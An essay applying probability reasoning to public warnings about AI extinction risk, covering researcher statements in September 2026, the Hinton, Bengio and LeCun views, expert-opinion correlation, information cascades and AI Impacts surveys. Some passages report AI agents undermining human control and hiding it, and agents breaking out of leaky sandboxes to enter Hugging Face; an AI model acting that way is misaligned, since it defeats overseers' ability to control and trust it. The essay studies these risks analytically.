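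In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport guesses that pressure towards worry also comes from an ideology that many people at AI companies have absorbed, in which superintelligence will either heal the world or destroy it. His guess would be hard to test from outside, but it points to a gap in the threshold model, which usually assumes that the silent people are the worried ones. At a company whose leaders talk about extinction, a researcher who puts the risk at one in a thousand may be the one keeping quiet.

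### The statements of September 2026

Jacob Coxon had spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. On 8 September he announced that he was leaving the industry, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear privately.

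That is a second-hand allegation of preference falsification, and it does not fit every executive. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, had told Axios the year before that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which is an alarming estimate even if his private one is worse.

Hubinger publicly backed Coxon with his estimate of more than 10% within a decade. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, then wrote a thread in a personal capacity saying that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction and that senior employees are generally more concerned than junior ones. He said many staff "desperately want to slow down". Lichtenberg reports that Joe Benton, also a safety researcher there, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

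The next day OpenAI's nonprofit announced that Christiano was joining its board. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he had worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and led its alignment research. In the OpenAI Foundation's announcement he said only that alignment "remains a difficult technical problem", which made the safety committee's job more important and more challenging. In his own post, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, he wrote that he now saw a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, all things considered. He presumably held the same belief throughout, but he described the problem very differently to the two audiences.

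### Old views and new ones

Millions of people heard Hubinger in September, but he revealed nothing that close followers of the field did not already know. In a public forum discussion in 2022, he had put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at about 80%. His new figure, "more than 10%", is only a lower limit and covers a narrower event, human extinction, within a shorter time, so the two estimates are compatible. He had also made his concern plain in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay he adapted from an internal Anthropic document and published in November 2025, though he thought most current models were pretty well aligned.

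Coxon's case is less clear. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that his breaking point was both that models are harder to monitor and that there is pressure to win. He had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that it would. He had at least changed his mind about what he was willing to be part of. Without an earlier estimate from him, nobody can say how much his view of the likelihood of catastrophe had changed. Marks and Benton were mostly describing what their colleagues already believed.

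Christiano did change his view, but Semafor overstated his earlier optimism when it described him as a longstanding believer that AI would advance fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. He seemed optimistic mainly in comparison with Yudkowsky. In April 2023 he had published estimates of a 22% chance of an AI takeover and a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI.

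He did, however, expect the danger later. In October 2023 he told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel that there was roughly a 15% chance that by 2030 AI would be capable of building a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures most of a star's energy. Combined with his 22%, this implies a takeover risk by 2030 of about:

0.15 × 0.22 ≈ 3%

In September 2026 he gave 15% for loss of control by September 2029, about five times his earlier estimate, over a shorter period. For expecting AI sooner to explain the whole rise, he would need to be about 68% sure that such AI will arrive within three years (0.15 / 0.22), assuming he still thinks it would lead to a takeover 22% of the time. He doesn't sound that sure, since he calls his forecast for the full automation of AI research extremely uncertain and thinks it could easily take anywhere from several months to several years.

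So he probably became more worried about control as well as timing, judging partly by his reasons. Developers train AI agents to get as much reward as they can, and he had long thought that this could in theory motivate them to undermine human control and hide that they had done so. He wrote that recent incidents suggest this is not just theoretical. He also now thinks that full automation could bring more algorithmic progress within six months than the field has made in nearly a decade. He once told readers to treat his numbers as having half a significant figure, so these are rough, but his statement contains more new judgment about AI systems than the others that week.

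Christiano has also had several reasons to say less than he believed. In the comments under his announcement, he confirmed that he had signed OpenAI's standard exit agreement, which he had not previously addressed in public. Another commenter described the agreement as a secret, lifelong promise that covered more than disparaging the company, and said OpenAI could make a signatory's shares worthless for revealing it. Christiano disagreed with that legal and practical analysis, and said he had held no OpenAI equity when he joined the US standards agency NIST and held none now. His position as a director gives him a new reason for restraint, and one reader thought his post would have been harsher without it. Outsiders can infer little from his earlier silence about OpenAI, and they may reasonably treat the 15% as a figure he was willing to defend from a board seat.

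The order of events that week partly resembles Granovetter's chain, with Coxon as the person willing to speak out before anyone else had. But Hubinger had spoken years earlier, and OpenAI presumably arranged Christiano's board seat before Coxon resigned. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had also jointly called for tools to slow automated AI development, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. A joint letter helps with the threshold problem because the organisers can collect names before anyone has to appear alone.

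### What a revealed belief is worth

When a researcher reveals an old worry, outsiders learn that they had undercounted the worried experts, not that anything new has happened in AI. In the earlier example, a listener who had counted a silent researcher as calm, and then learns that the researcher was alarmed all along, should raise their estimate from 3.9% to 13.6%. The whole increase corrects the listener's mistake about what the researcher believed. Someone who already knew Hubinger's 2022 figure should not have changed their estimate when he spoke in 2026.

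The opposite mistake is to treat an old worry as a reaction to the newest models. Hubinger was already at 80% before ChatGPT existed, so his recent alarm doesn't show that the unreleased systems he works with are frightening, though they may be.

Anonymous surveys can help show how much of a public shift comes from researchers revealing views they already held, because people who answer in private have less to fear. Nolan cites one that AI Impacts, a research group, ran among machine-learning researchers in the summer of 2022, months before ChatGPT was released. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when the question was specifically about losing control. When the group repeated the first question in late 2023, the median was still 5%, although the date by which respondents expected AI to outperform people at every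 task had moved 13 years earlier.

Hundreds of researchers signed public warnings between the two surveys, but the median stayed at 5%. This suggests that many of them were saying publicly what a good part of the field already thought, and that they had changed their minds mainly about timing. The evidence isn't conclusive, because people often choose a round number like 5% when they are unsure, and only about one in six of the researchers contacted in 2022 replied.

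If Marks is right about seniority, his remark would correct the count for many people at once. But it comes from one employee's impression of colleagues, and there are at least two explanations for the pattern. Senior people may see more worrying results, or people who were already worried may have joined AI companies early and risen. The second explanation probably accounts for some of the pattern at Anthropic, because former OpenAI employees founded it partly out of concern about safety.

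### What a costly statement proves

Many readers took Hubinger's post for fear marketing in the weeks before Anthropic's planned stock-market listing, as Axios reported. Coxon had an answer to that suspicion. He had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. (He still holds equity in OpenAI, so he gave up only part of his stake in the industry.)

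A sacrifice is evidence of sincerity because insincere people are less likely to make it. Suppose a listener thinks that half of all warnings from AI companies are marketing. If a sincere researcher would give up company shares with a probability of 5% and an insincere one with a probability of 0.5%, the sacrifice multiplies the odds of sincerity by 10, which raises the listener's probability that the researcher is sincere from 50% to 91%. A bigger sacrifice could only bring that probability closer to 100%. It could not make the warning stronger evidence of risk than any other sincere warning. If a sincere warning has a likelihood ratio of 3, a listener who starts with a 5% probability that the risk is real cannot go above 13.6%.

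People also make large sacrifices for false beliefs. In 2011 Robert Fitzpatrick, a retired New York transit worker who clearly believed that Judgment Day would come on 21 May, spent about $140,000 of his savings on advertisements warning of it.

Newport accepts that the Anthropic staff mean what they say but rejects their claim. He thinks their fears concern a narrow kind of AI agent, one with hacking tools and few safety checks that runs for days without supervision, and that the companies could simply stop building it. He also doubts that agents built on language models can become superintelligent, because he thinks the models' abilities are too uneven. That doubt became harder to maintain when OpenAI announced, on the day Coxon resigned, that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. Coxon's lost shares are evidence of sincerity, which Newport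 already accepts, so they don't answer his argument, whether or not it is right.

The other speakers gave up less than it seemed. Hinton was retiring anyway, and Hubinger and Marks spoke while still employed. Hubinger's old estimate is better evidence of his sincerity, because he gave it before he joined Anthropic, when he had no Anthropic product to promote.

Audiences may not trust a speaker more for making a sacrifice. In an experiment by Lyons and colleagues, viewers did not trust the environmentalist Mark Lynas more for his costly change of sides. But Lynas's viewers could follow a short argument about crops, whereas few readers of Coxon's post could judge whether Anthropic's oversight is adequate. Because those readers have less of an argument to go on, Coxon's lost shares may influence them more than Lynas's broken alliances influenced his viewers.

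## How far the reversals are independent of one another

Hinton, Bengio and Hofstadter all became alarmed in 2023. If each alarm has a likelihood ratio of 3 and the three are independent, together they multiply a listener's odds by 27, which raises a credence from 5% to 59%. One alarm alone raises it to 13.6%. Alarms are independent if, whatever the truth about AI, one person's alarm doesn't make anyone else's more likely. These three clearly aren't independent, but Hinton and Bengio influenced each other less at the start than a reader of the May 2023 headlines might think.

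### Who influenced whom

Hinton became acutely aware of the existential threat at the beginning of 2023, he told Nicholas Thompson a year later in Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Geoffrey Hinton*. Bengio's concern grew over the same winter, and he signed the pause letter in March. According to Matuschak's *Many eminent AI scientists fear (various kinds of) AI risk*, Bengio wrote on 5 April that an "unexpected acceleration" had changed his opinion and that he probably wouldn't have signed a year earlier. Hinton didn't sign the letter, but his CBS interview aired within days of it. In TIME's 2023 profile *Yoshua Bengio*, which calls Hinton his mentor, Bengio said the two had reached very similar conclusions "without talking to each other", which is consistent with these dates.

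Hinton's and Bengio's statements since May 2023 are less independent than their earlier ones, because by then the two were talking. Two days after the news that Hinton had left Google, Bengio told the Associated Press that he was "pretty much aligned" with Hinton's concerns (Claims Journal, 2023). The main difference he saw was that Hinton was "kind of a pessimistic person" and he himself was more of an optimist. On 23 May Bengio published *How Rogue AIs may Arise* (2023), an essay on how people might lose control of AI, and Hinton is the first person he thanks for comments on the draft. A week later both men headed the signatures on a one-sentence statement about the risk of extinction. In October they were listed first on a paper that warned of an irreversible loss of human control.

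Bengio credits Hinton's Cambridge lecture of 25 May with explaining why human-level AI would soon become superhuman. But in an essay published two days before the lecture, Bengio had already argued that copies of an AI system could pool their experience, and had cited papers from 2012 and 2016 on training one network across many machines. He may have worked out the argument from research he knew or got it from Hinton's comments on the draft.

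Russell influenced Bengio's view of the danger itself. Bengio told the journalist Garrison Lovely, in *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are “Playing Dice with Humanity’s Future”*, that Russell's book made him see that building safe AI was not so easy. When his timeline shortened, he put the two beliefs together, "like, one plus one equals two". A reader who has already counted Russell's opinion on control should add little weight for Bengio's. Russell had published his warning in 2019, so he doesn't count as a third reversal.

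However, persuasion can't be the whole explanation, because it had failed for years. Bengio told Lovely that David Krueger, whose master's degree he supervised, had worried about these risks for a decade, but that he himself hadn't paid much attention. The new factor in the winter of 2022–23 was ChatGPT.

The strongest link between the three men's reversals is that they were reacting to some of the same language models. The University of Toronto's *The Godfather in Conversation* connects Hinton's worry with ChatGPT and Google's PaLM, Bengio was reacting to ChatGPT and GPT-4, and ChatGPT impressed Hofstadter too. Their agreement helps guard against one of them misjudging the evidence, but not against a flaw in the evidence they shared. If fluent language is a bad guide to how close superhuman AI is, it misled all three.

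### Two routes to the same conclusion

Hinton and Bengio interpreted the models differently. Hinton had failed to make brain-like analog hardware learn as well as digital networks, so he concluded that the machines might far surpass people. Bengio had spent nearly a decade trying to give neural networks slow, deliberate reasoning, which psychologists call "system 2". He took GPT-4's progress and his own research as signs that the gap was closing, and concluded that the machines might soon match people.

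They also disagreed about the brain. Hinton suspects that backpropagation learns better than the brain does. In his essay of 23 May, Bengio grants that evolution gave brains useful built-in assumptions that current AI lacks, and he had been researching how to copy them. He adds that evolution was limited to about 12 watts per brain, while a cluster of 10,000 AI chips uses around a million watts. If Hinton is wrong about backpropagation, Bengio's forecast is unaffected, because it doesn't rely on that claim. This independence is real, but it concerns how capable AI will become, not whether people will lose control of it.

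LeCun worked in Hinton's laboratory in the 1980s, helped to build the same field and saw the same public models, yet he has played down the existential threat (The Guardian, *‘Godfather of AI’ shortens odds of the technology wiping out humanity*, 2024). Their shared background evidently didn't determine their views on risk.

Hinton and Bengio both forecast AI smarter than people in 5 to 20 years, but the matching range is weak evidence that one copied the other. People like round numbers, and the two men expressed different levels of confidence. Hinton offered his range "without much confidence", while Bengio gave his as a 95% interval in his FAQ and a 90% interval a little later.

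### The effective number of opinions

Suppose *n* people make estimates that are equally accurate on average, and the errors of any two of them have a correlation of ρ. A correlation of 0 means that one person's error tells nothing about another's, and 1 means that everyone makes the same error. Their average is then as accurate as the average of this many independent estimates:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

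The formula follows from the variance of an average. If each error has variance σ², the average of *n* correlated estimates has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n, and the average of *m* independent ones has variance σ²/m. Setting these equal and solving for *m* gives the effective number. Three opinions with a correlation of 0.7 count as 3/2.4, or 1.25, independent ones.

| Correlation of errors | 2 opinions | 3 opinions | 10 opinions | Upper limit |
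|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 10 | none |
| 0.3 | 1.54 | 1.88 | 2.70 | 3.33 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.50 | 1.82 | 2.00 |
| 0.7 | 1.18 | 1.25 | 1.37 | 1.43 |
| 0.9 | 1.05 | 1.07 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

If experts are equally reliable and the errors of each pair have correlation ρ, then any number of them provides at most as much evidence as 1/ρ independent experts. At a correlation of 0.7, that is about 1.4 experts. Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler, who study how to combine expert judgements, pointed out this limit in 1985.

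As a rough shortcut, a listener can raise the likelihood ratio of one alarm to the power of the effective number of opinions. With a ratio of 3 and 1.25 effective opinions, the three alarms multiply the odds by about 3.9 and raise the listener's probability from 5% to 17%, compared with 59% if the alarms were independent.

Nobody knows ρ, the correlation between the three men's errors. Measuring it would take many questions that all three had answered and whose answers are now known. Two people who are usually right will often agree even if their errors are uncorrelated, so frequent agreement alone doesn't show that ρ is high. For the date of superhuman AI, a value between 0.5 and 0.8 seems plausible, given the shared models and the separate routes. Even at 0.3, three opinions carry less weight than two independent ones.

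### Information cascades

A new opinion sometimes adds no evidence. In 1992 the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described the *information cascade*, in which people follow earlier opinions instead of their own evidence.

Suppose researchers say, one after another, whether they think AI is dangerous. Each hears the earlier statements but not the reasons for them, and also has a private signal, such as an experiment, that is right 70% of the time. They all start at even odds, and anyone whose evidence balances exactly follows their own signal.

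Ana speaks first and declares what her signal indicates, which is danger. Ben is next. If his signal also indicates danger, he agrees with her. If it indicates safety, it cancels hers and he declares safety, by the rule for ties. So when Ben declares danger, everyone can tell that his signal indicated danger too. Chloe's signal indicates safety. Each signal for danger multiplies her odds by 7/3 and her own multiplies them by 3/7:

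7/3 × 7/3 × 3/7 = 7/3

Odds of 7 to 3 mean a credence of 70%, so Chloe declares danger despite her own signal. She would have declared danger whatever her signal was, so Dev, who speaks next, learns nothing from her. He is in the same position and also declares danger, as does everyone after him. A listener who understands this should be 84% sure of danger after Ben speaks and still 84% sure after the thousandth declaration.

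Ana and Ben both have the right signal with probability 49% and both have the wrong one with probability 9%. Otherwise their signals cancel out, and the next pair starts afresh. The crowd therefore settles on the wrong answer 15.5% of the time (0.09/0.58), however large it is. If 101 researchers instead revealed their signals and took a majority vote, they would be wrong less than once in 10,000 times. In a 1997 laboratory experiment by the economists Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt, volunteers guessed in turn which of two urns a ball had come from, and cascades like this formed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which the early guesses made one possible.

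Hinton's and Bengio's reversals don't fit the model well, because both men published their reasons and neither seems to have overruled his own evidence. The later signatures are better candidates. According to Lovely, hundreds of researchers and other notable figures signed the extinction statement that Hinton and Bengio headed. An outsider can't tell how many would have signed without those two names.

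In the model, a person who breaks with the crowd reveals more than one who joins it, because only strong private evidence can outweigh the earlier declarations. By that reasoning, an outsider learns more from LeCun's dissent than from another signature, as long as LeCun gave his old colleagues' opinions some weight before rejecting them. If he gave them none, the outsider learns only what LeCun would have thought anyway.

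Cascades also depend on people announcing only a yes or a no. If Chloe had to state a credence, she would say 70%, but she would say 93% if her signal had pointed to danger, so Dev could work out her signal. Experts who publish probabilities can therefore let listeners recover their evidence, but only if the listeners know how much of each number came from other people.

### Hinton's two estimates

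In June 2024 METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published a question-and-answer session with Hinton. About 38 minutes in, he said he actually thought the existential risk was more than 50%, but that he didn't say so because other people thought it was lower. After taking into account "the opinions of everybody I know", he found 10 to 20% plausible. He added that people certainly had a good chance of surviving, but needed to think very hard about how.

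The press usually reports either Hinton's independent impression, above 50%, or his all-things-considered belief, 10 to 20%, but not both. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, on the If Anyone Builds It website for Soares and Yudkowsky's book, quotes only the figure above 50%. Six months after the METR session, The Guardian reported only the 10 to 20%, as a sign that Hinton had "shortened the odds", though he had given the same range in June. The website's figure is at least two and a half times the newspaper's, so its readers would think Hinton much more worried.

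A footnote on the website says that Hinton had put Yudkowsky's confidence in catastrophe at 99.999% earlier in the recording, and that this was far too high. If Hinton meant that figure seriously, he was wrong about at least one of the opinions he was taking into account.

Some invented numbers show what happens to the adjusted figure once it is published. Suppose Hinton's own estimate is 55%, each of four colleagues independently says 5%, and he gives all five opinions equal weight:

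(55% + 4 × 5%) / 5 = 15%

A journalist then asks all five for a number, hears 15% from Hinton and 5% from each colleague, and averages them:

(15% + 4 × 5%) / 5 = 7%

The journalist has counted the colleagues twice, so Hinton's own estimate has a weight of a fifth of a fifth, or 4%, instead of one fifth.

If the colleagues adjusted in the same way, all five would say 15%. The average would be correct, but the journalist would report that five experts agree, even though one thinks catastrophe more likely than not and the others think it improbable. The same problem affects the apparent agreement between Hinton's 10 to 20% and Bengio's 20%. Bengio built his figure from his own estimates of the separate steps, so the comparable figure from Hinton is "more than 50%", which is far higher.

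Adjusting toward colleagues' estimates also hides changes of mind. In the example, if Hinton's own estimate rose from 55% to 80%, his published figure would rise only from 15% to 20%. This may be why he could tell CNN in December 2025 that he had become more worried and still give 10 to 20%. His published figure can also change when his own estimate doesn't. If the four colleagues' estimates rose from 5% to 10%, it would rise from 15% to 19%.

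In an experiment published in 2011, Jan Lorenz and colleagues repeatedly asked 144 students in Zurich factual questions, such as the length of a border. Students who saw one another's answers gave increasingly similar answers and grew more confident, but the group as a whole became no more accurate. Their closer agreement was therefore not a good reason to trust the answers more.

### The case for adjusting

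Hinton may still have been right to adjust. Forecasters often score a probability by squaring the difference between it and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

| | Catastrophe happens | It does not |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of the five separate estimates | 0.7625 | 0.0625 |
| Score of their 15% average | 0.7225 | 0.0225 |

The averaged forecast is better by 0.04 either way, which is exactly the variance of the five estimates. Under this score, the gap equals the variance for any set of forecasts, so someone who doesn't know which of the five is the best judge will do better, on average, with the mean than with an estimate picked at random. Hinton's own estimate may still beat the mean, because he may be the best judge. But most people overrate their own judgment relative to other people's. In experiments that the psychologists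 Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger published in 2000, people gave advice less weight than it deserved.

Hinton has an extra reason for modesty because he calls his numbers guesses, and noisier estimates gain more from being averaged with other people's. Bengio similarly thinks that people who accept they may be wrong should combine all the views that are consistent with facts and logic, including those they disagree with.

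However, equal weights are right only if the five people's errors are equally independent. If the four calm colleagues are calm for the same reason, such as never having read the arguments, their errors are correlated too. At a correlation of 0.7, they count as 4/3.1, or about 1.3, independent opinions. If Hinton's errors are unrelated to theirs, his estimate should get about 44% of the weight, which raises the combined figure from 15% to 27%. So a calm majority should be discounted for correlation just as a group of alarmed experts is, and Hinton may have deferred too much.

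The adjusted figure is better for Hinton's own decisions, such as how to spend his time, while the unadjusted one is more useful to anyone collecting opinions. Bengio came close to a way of getting both with his poll for AI and policy experts, which contained four statements about superhuman AI. He put the questions before his arguments and suggested that readers might answer again after reading them. Researchers who recorded both sets of answers, and kept respondents from seeing one another's answers until the end, would have each person's independent impression as well as their revised view.

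## Which changes of mind get noticed

Even a listener who allows for shared evidence and mutual influence hears only about the changes of mind that reach the public. Suppose a field has 200 senior researchers, and in one year ten become more worried about AI and ten become less worried. If the press reports eight of the first group and one of the second, experts will seem to be growing more worried, although opinion in the field as a whole has not changed.

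Suppose the press reports 80% of the researchers who become more worried about AI risk and 10% of those who become less worried. If ten researchers moved each way, readers would hear about eight who became more worried and one who became less worried. If the field had shifted, with 14 becoming more worried and six less, readers would hear about roughly eleven of the first group and one or none of the second. Few readers could tell the two cases apart. A reader who knew both reporting rates could correct for them by dividing, since 8/0.8 and 1/0.1 both equal 10. But nobody has measured those rates, and a small error in the lower one changes the estimate a lot. If the press reported 20% of the researchers who became less worried, the one reported case would imply five people instead of ten.

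One famous case is even weaker evidence. Each of the 200 has a 4% chance (5% × 80%) of becoming alarmed and making the news that year, so the chance that at least one does is:

1 − 0.96²⁰⁰ ≈ 99.97%

If each senior researcher has a 4% chance of becoming alarmed, and evidence of risk would double that to 8%, then in a large field at least one is almost certain to become alarmed with or without the evidence. Hearing that *some* senior researcher has become alarmed therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1. If the listener had picked one researcher in advance and then heard that this person had become alarmed, the ratio would be 2.

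The winners of the 2018 Turing Award are close to a sample chosen in advance, because the judges picked them years before the public argument of 2023. Hinton and Bengio became alarmed and LeCun did not. With the earlier invented figures (a 30% chance of alarm if the risk is high and 10% if it is low), that result has a likelihood ratio of 3 × 3 × 0.78, or about 7, if the three reacted independently. If Hinton's and Bengio's errors have a correlation of 0.7, their alarms count as only 1.18 independent ones and the ratio falls to about 2.8, which raises a listener's probability that the risk is high from 5% to 13%. Counting these three is a fairer test than counting whoever is in the news, though the result still mostly concerns timing.

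### What reaches the public

People who become less worried about AI risk have little reason to publicise it and are unlikely to resign from an AI company over it. An admission of error also makes a better headline when the news is bad. In November 2026 the military news site Defense One used an expert's words "I was seriously wrong" in the headline of a story about superintelligent AI arriving as soon as the next year (Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*).

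After Coxon resigned in September, several people who publicly estimated the risk gave high numbers. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists Hubinger's estimate with two others. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50%, with no time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. A colleague who put the risk at 1% would probably not have made the news that week.

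The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained about the coverage at the time, calling Coxon "the media darling of the moment" in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026). He defended Coxon against personal attacks and liked that the resignation had shown what people inside the companies were thinking. But he thought Coxon was partly speculating, sometimes outside his expertise, and that journalists too rarely distinguish speculation from what a person is in a position to know.

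Lists of famous people's estimates have the same problem. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives eleven, drawn partly from Wikipedia and the campaign group PauseAI. All are 10% or higher except LeCun's, which is under 0.01%. The median is about 20%, compared with 5% in AI Impacts' survey of researchers. The list also includes Elon Musk and Vitalik Buterin, founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, though neither is an AI researcher.

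Readers can easily mistake a list of prominent names for a trend. In a video script from around the time of the 2023 reversals, the forum writer jai cited Hinton, Bengio and the leading AI companies, and concluded that "a growing share of experts" expected machines to take control. Those names do show that some real experts take the danger seriously, which was jai's main point. To show that the share was growing, jai would have needed to compare the share of worried researchers at two dates.

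The press does cover some calm researchers. It often presents LeCun as the dissenter among three famous colleagues, and Fortune put Bengio's new optimism in a headline. So a 10% reporting rate is probably too low for a Turing winner, though it may be too high for nearly everyone else.

### LeCun's unchanged view

LeCun called the idea of an existential threat "preposterously ridiculous" in June 2023 (Taylor, 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*), and he has held that view ever since. On 1 October, Fortune ran an interview with him under the headline *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026). The headline slightly misapplies the quote. In the article, he has "zero concerns" about recent incidents with rogue AI agents, including the July break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and he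 isn't worried "at all" about extinction.

LeCun's first reason is that today's systems are not very intelligent. In April he told an audience that language models fool people into thinking they are smart because they manipulate language well, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). He thinks human-like intelligence needs a different approach.

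In Seoul on 12 October he called an AI takeover science fiction, the Korean outlet iNews24 reported. He expected progress to come gradually in many separate areas, so that no superhuman system could suddenly appear and dominate people. He also said that today's AI mostly reproduces existing human knowledge, except in mathematics and software. That exception is a big one because AI research consists largely of mathematics and software, and many forecasters who expect superhuman AI soon think it will come from AI systems that automate this research.

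LeCun's other main reason concerns control. He told Forlini that the rogue agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do", and that the sandboxes, the sealed environments meant to contain them, were leaky and badly designed. He said in Seoul that, given proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jet aircraft. But he also told Forlini that many AI labs lack a fundamental understanding of cybersecurity. If he is right, the failures are preventable but the companies might still fail to prevent them, so an outsider who accepts everything he says about the incidents could reasonably become more worried.

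He also questions other people's motives. He called Amodei "deluded" and said that many people in AI safety have an agenda, by which he meant effective altruism, a philosophical movement that has long treated AI as a major danger. If the movement makes its members worry regardless of the evidence, their alarm should count for less, but that would not make AI any safer.

LeCun also thinks the warnings do harm. In Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), he called extinction fears "extremely destructive" and warned that they damage teenagers' mental health. Someone who believes that has a reason to sound calm in public, as Fermi did, though LeCun's bluntness makes it hard to believe he is hiding anything.

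How much LeCun's calm should reassure a listener depends on how easily evidence could have alarmed him. In the earlier example, an ordinary expert's calm lowered a listener's probability that the risk is high from 5% to 3.9%. LeCun is more like the sceptic whom evidence alarms with probability 6% if the risk is high and 1% if it is low. The sceptic's calm has a likelihood ratio of 0.94/0.99, or 0.95, and lowers the listener's probability only from 5% to 4.8%. If each of the three years since 2023 brought fresh evidence that could have alarmed LeCun, the ratios multiply to 0.86 and the listener's probability falls to 4.3%.

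In the example, LeCun's calm counts as a response to evidence, and he also has a stake in the question. His company, AMI Labs, is developing the kind of alternative to language models that he says the field needs, so it would suffer if language models turned out to be enough. But he held his view before he founded the company, so the company can't have caused it.

### Moves towards less worry

Bengio told Goldman (2026), in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*, that his optimism had risen "by a big margin". Three years earlier he had felt "desperate", with no idea how anyone could fix the problem. His new hope rests on what he calls Scientist AI, a system LawZero would train to predict truthfully how the world works, rather than to please or persuade people. Companies could use it to check the actions of more autonomous systems. He was "very confident" that people can build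 AI without hidden goals, and increasingly confident that it would take a reasonable number of years. He admitted that few of the people who focus on catastrophic risk share this belief.

Ten months later he was warning of disaster again. The interview he gave for CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* (2026), published on 24 November, presents him as worried that society isn't ready for what is coming. He need not have changed his mind in between, because the two statements concern different things. A safe design reduces the risk only if it is ready in time and the companies use it. Assuming that such a design would remove the danger completely:

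P(loss of control) = L × (1 − s × a)

L is the chance of loss of control without the safe design, s is the chance the design is ready in time, and a is the chance companies adopt it. In this example, L is 40% and Bengio's research raises s from 10% to 50%.

| Chance of adoption | Risk when s is 10% | Risk when s is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 39% | 36% |
| 80% | 37% | 24% |

If companies are unlikely to adopt the design, a fivefold rise in the chance of having it barely reduces the risk. Bengio seems to doubt that they will adopt it. He told Goldman that competition pushes them towards ever more powerful systems, and he had earlier said that agents are where they "can make the fast buck". So in January he changed his mind a lot about whether a solution exists, but probably much less about the chance of catastrophe.

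Hinton's hope that people could give AI something like maternal instincts also concerns machines that nobody has built. In September 2026 he said that today's systems care mainly about achieving whatever goal people give them, and that "at present, their main concern is not our well-being" (quoted by Ma). His published risk estimate has not fallen to match his hope. He and Bengio have both become more hopeful about a possible remedy but still expect danger without it.

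Other well-known researchers who became less worried about loss of control are hard to find. Some forecasters did move towards later dates for a while, but that was a change of view about timing. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, had AI going from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027. The project is a small forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), by two members of the group, found that measurable quantities had progressed at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, the same transition would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029.

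### Surveys of the whole field

Most of the people who became less worried, or came to expect AI to arrive later, appear only in anonymous survey results. AI Impacts runs the longest series of these surveys, polling researchers who have recently published at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the 2022 and 2023 results and compares them with those from 2016.

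| Survey | Respondents | Even odds of AI outperforming people at every task | Even odds that AI could do every job | Median chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 5% |

AI researchers as a whole shortened their timelines in the same period as the field's famous members. Their forecast date for human-level AI moved only one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, although OpenAI released GPT-3 in that period. It then moved 13 years earlier between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, when ChatGPT came out and Hinton and Bengio went public with their concerns. Hinton's own forecast moved about twice as far. The middle of his range fell from about 40 years away to about 12.

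The survey also found that researchers had moved some forecasts later, but these changes did not make headlines. Grace and colleagues asked researchers about 32 tasks in both 2022 and 2023, and in 2023 they expected 21 of them sooner than they had in 2022 and 11 later. Of the 18 tasks that also appeared in the 2016 survey, researchers now expected 15 later than they had in 2016.

The forecast dates depend heavily on how the question is worded. In 2023 AI Impacts asked some researchers for the chance of human-level AI by certain years, and their forecast reached a 50% chance in 34 years. It asked others for the years by which the chance would reach certain levels, and their forecast reached 50% in only 17 years. That gap is larger than the change in forecasts after a year of dramatic progress. The shift toward earlier dates is still real, because both surveys used the same mix of wordings,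 and even the later 2023 date was sooner than the 2022 survey's combined forecast of 37 years.

The median estimate of danger did not change. This fits the split of risk into two factors, since a shorter timeline hardly affects an estimate with no deadline. Answers to some related questions were also stable. For example, in both 2022 and 2023, the median respondent gave even odds to the argument that AI systems doing nearly all research would speed up technological progress more than tenfold within five years.

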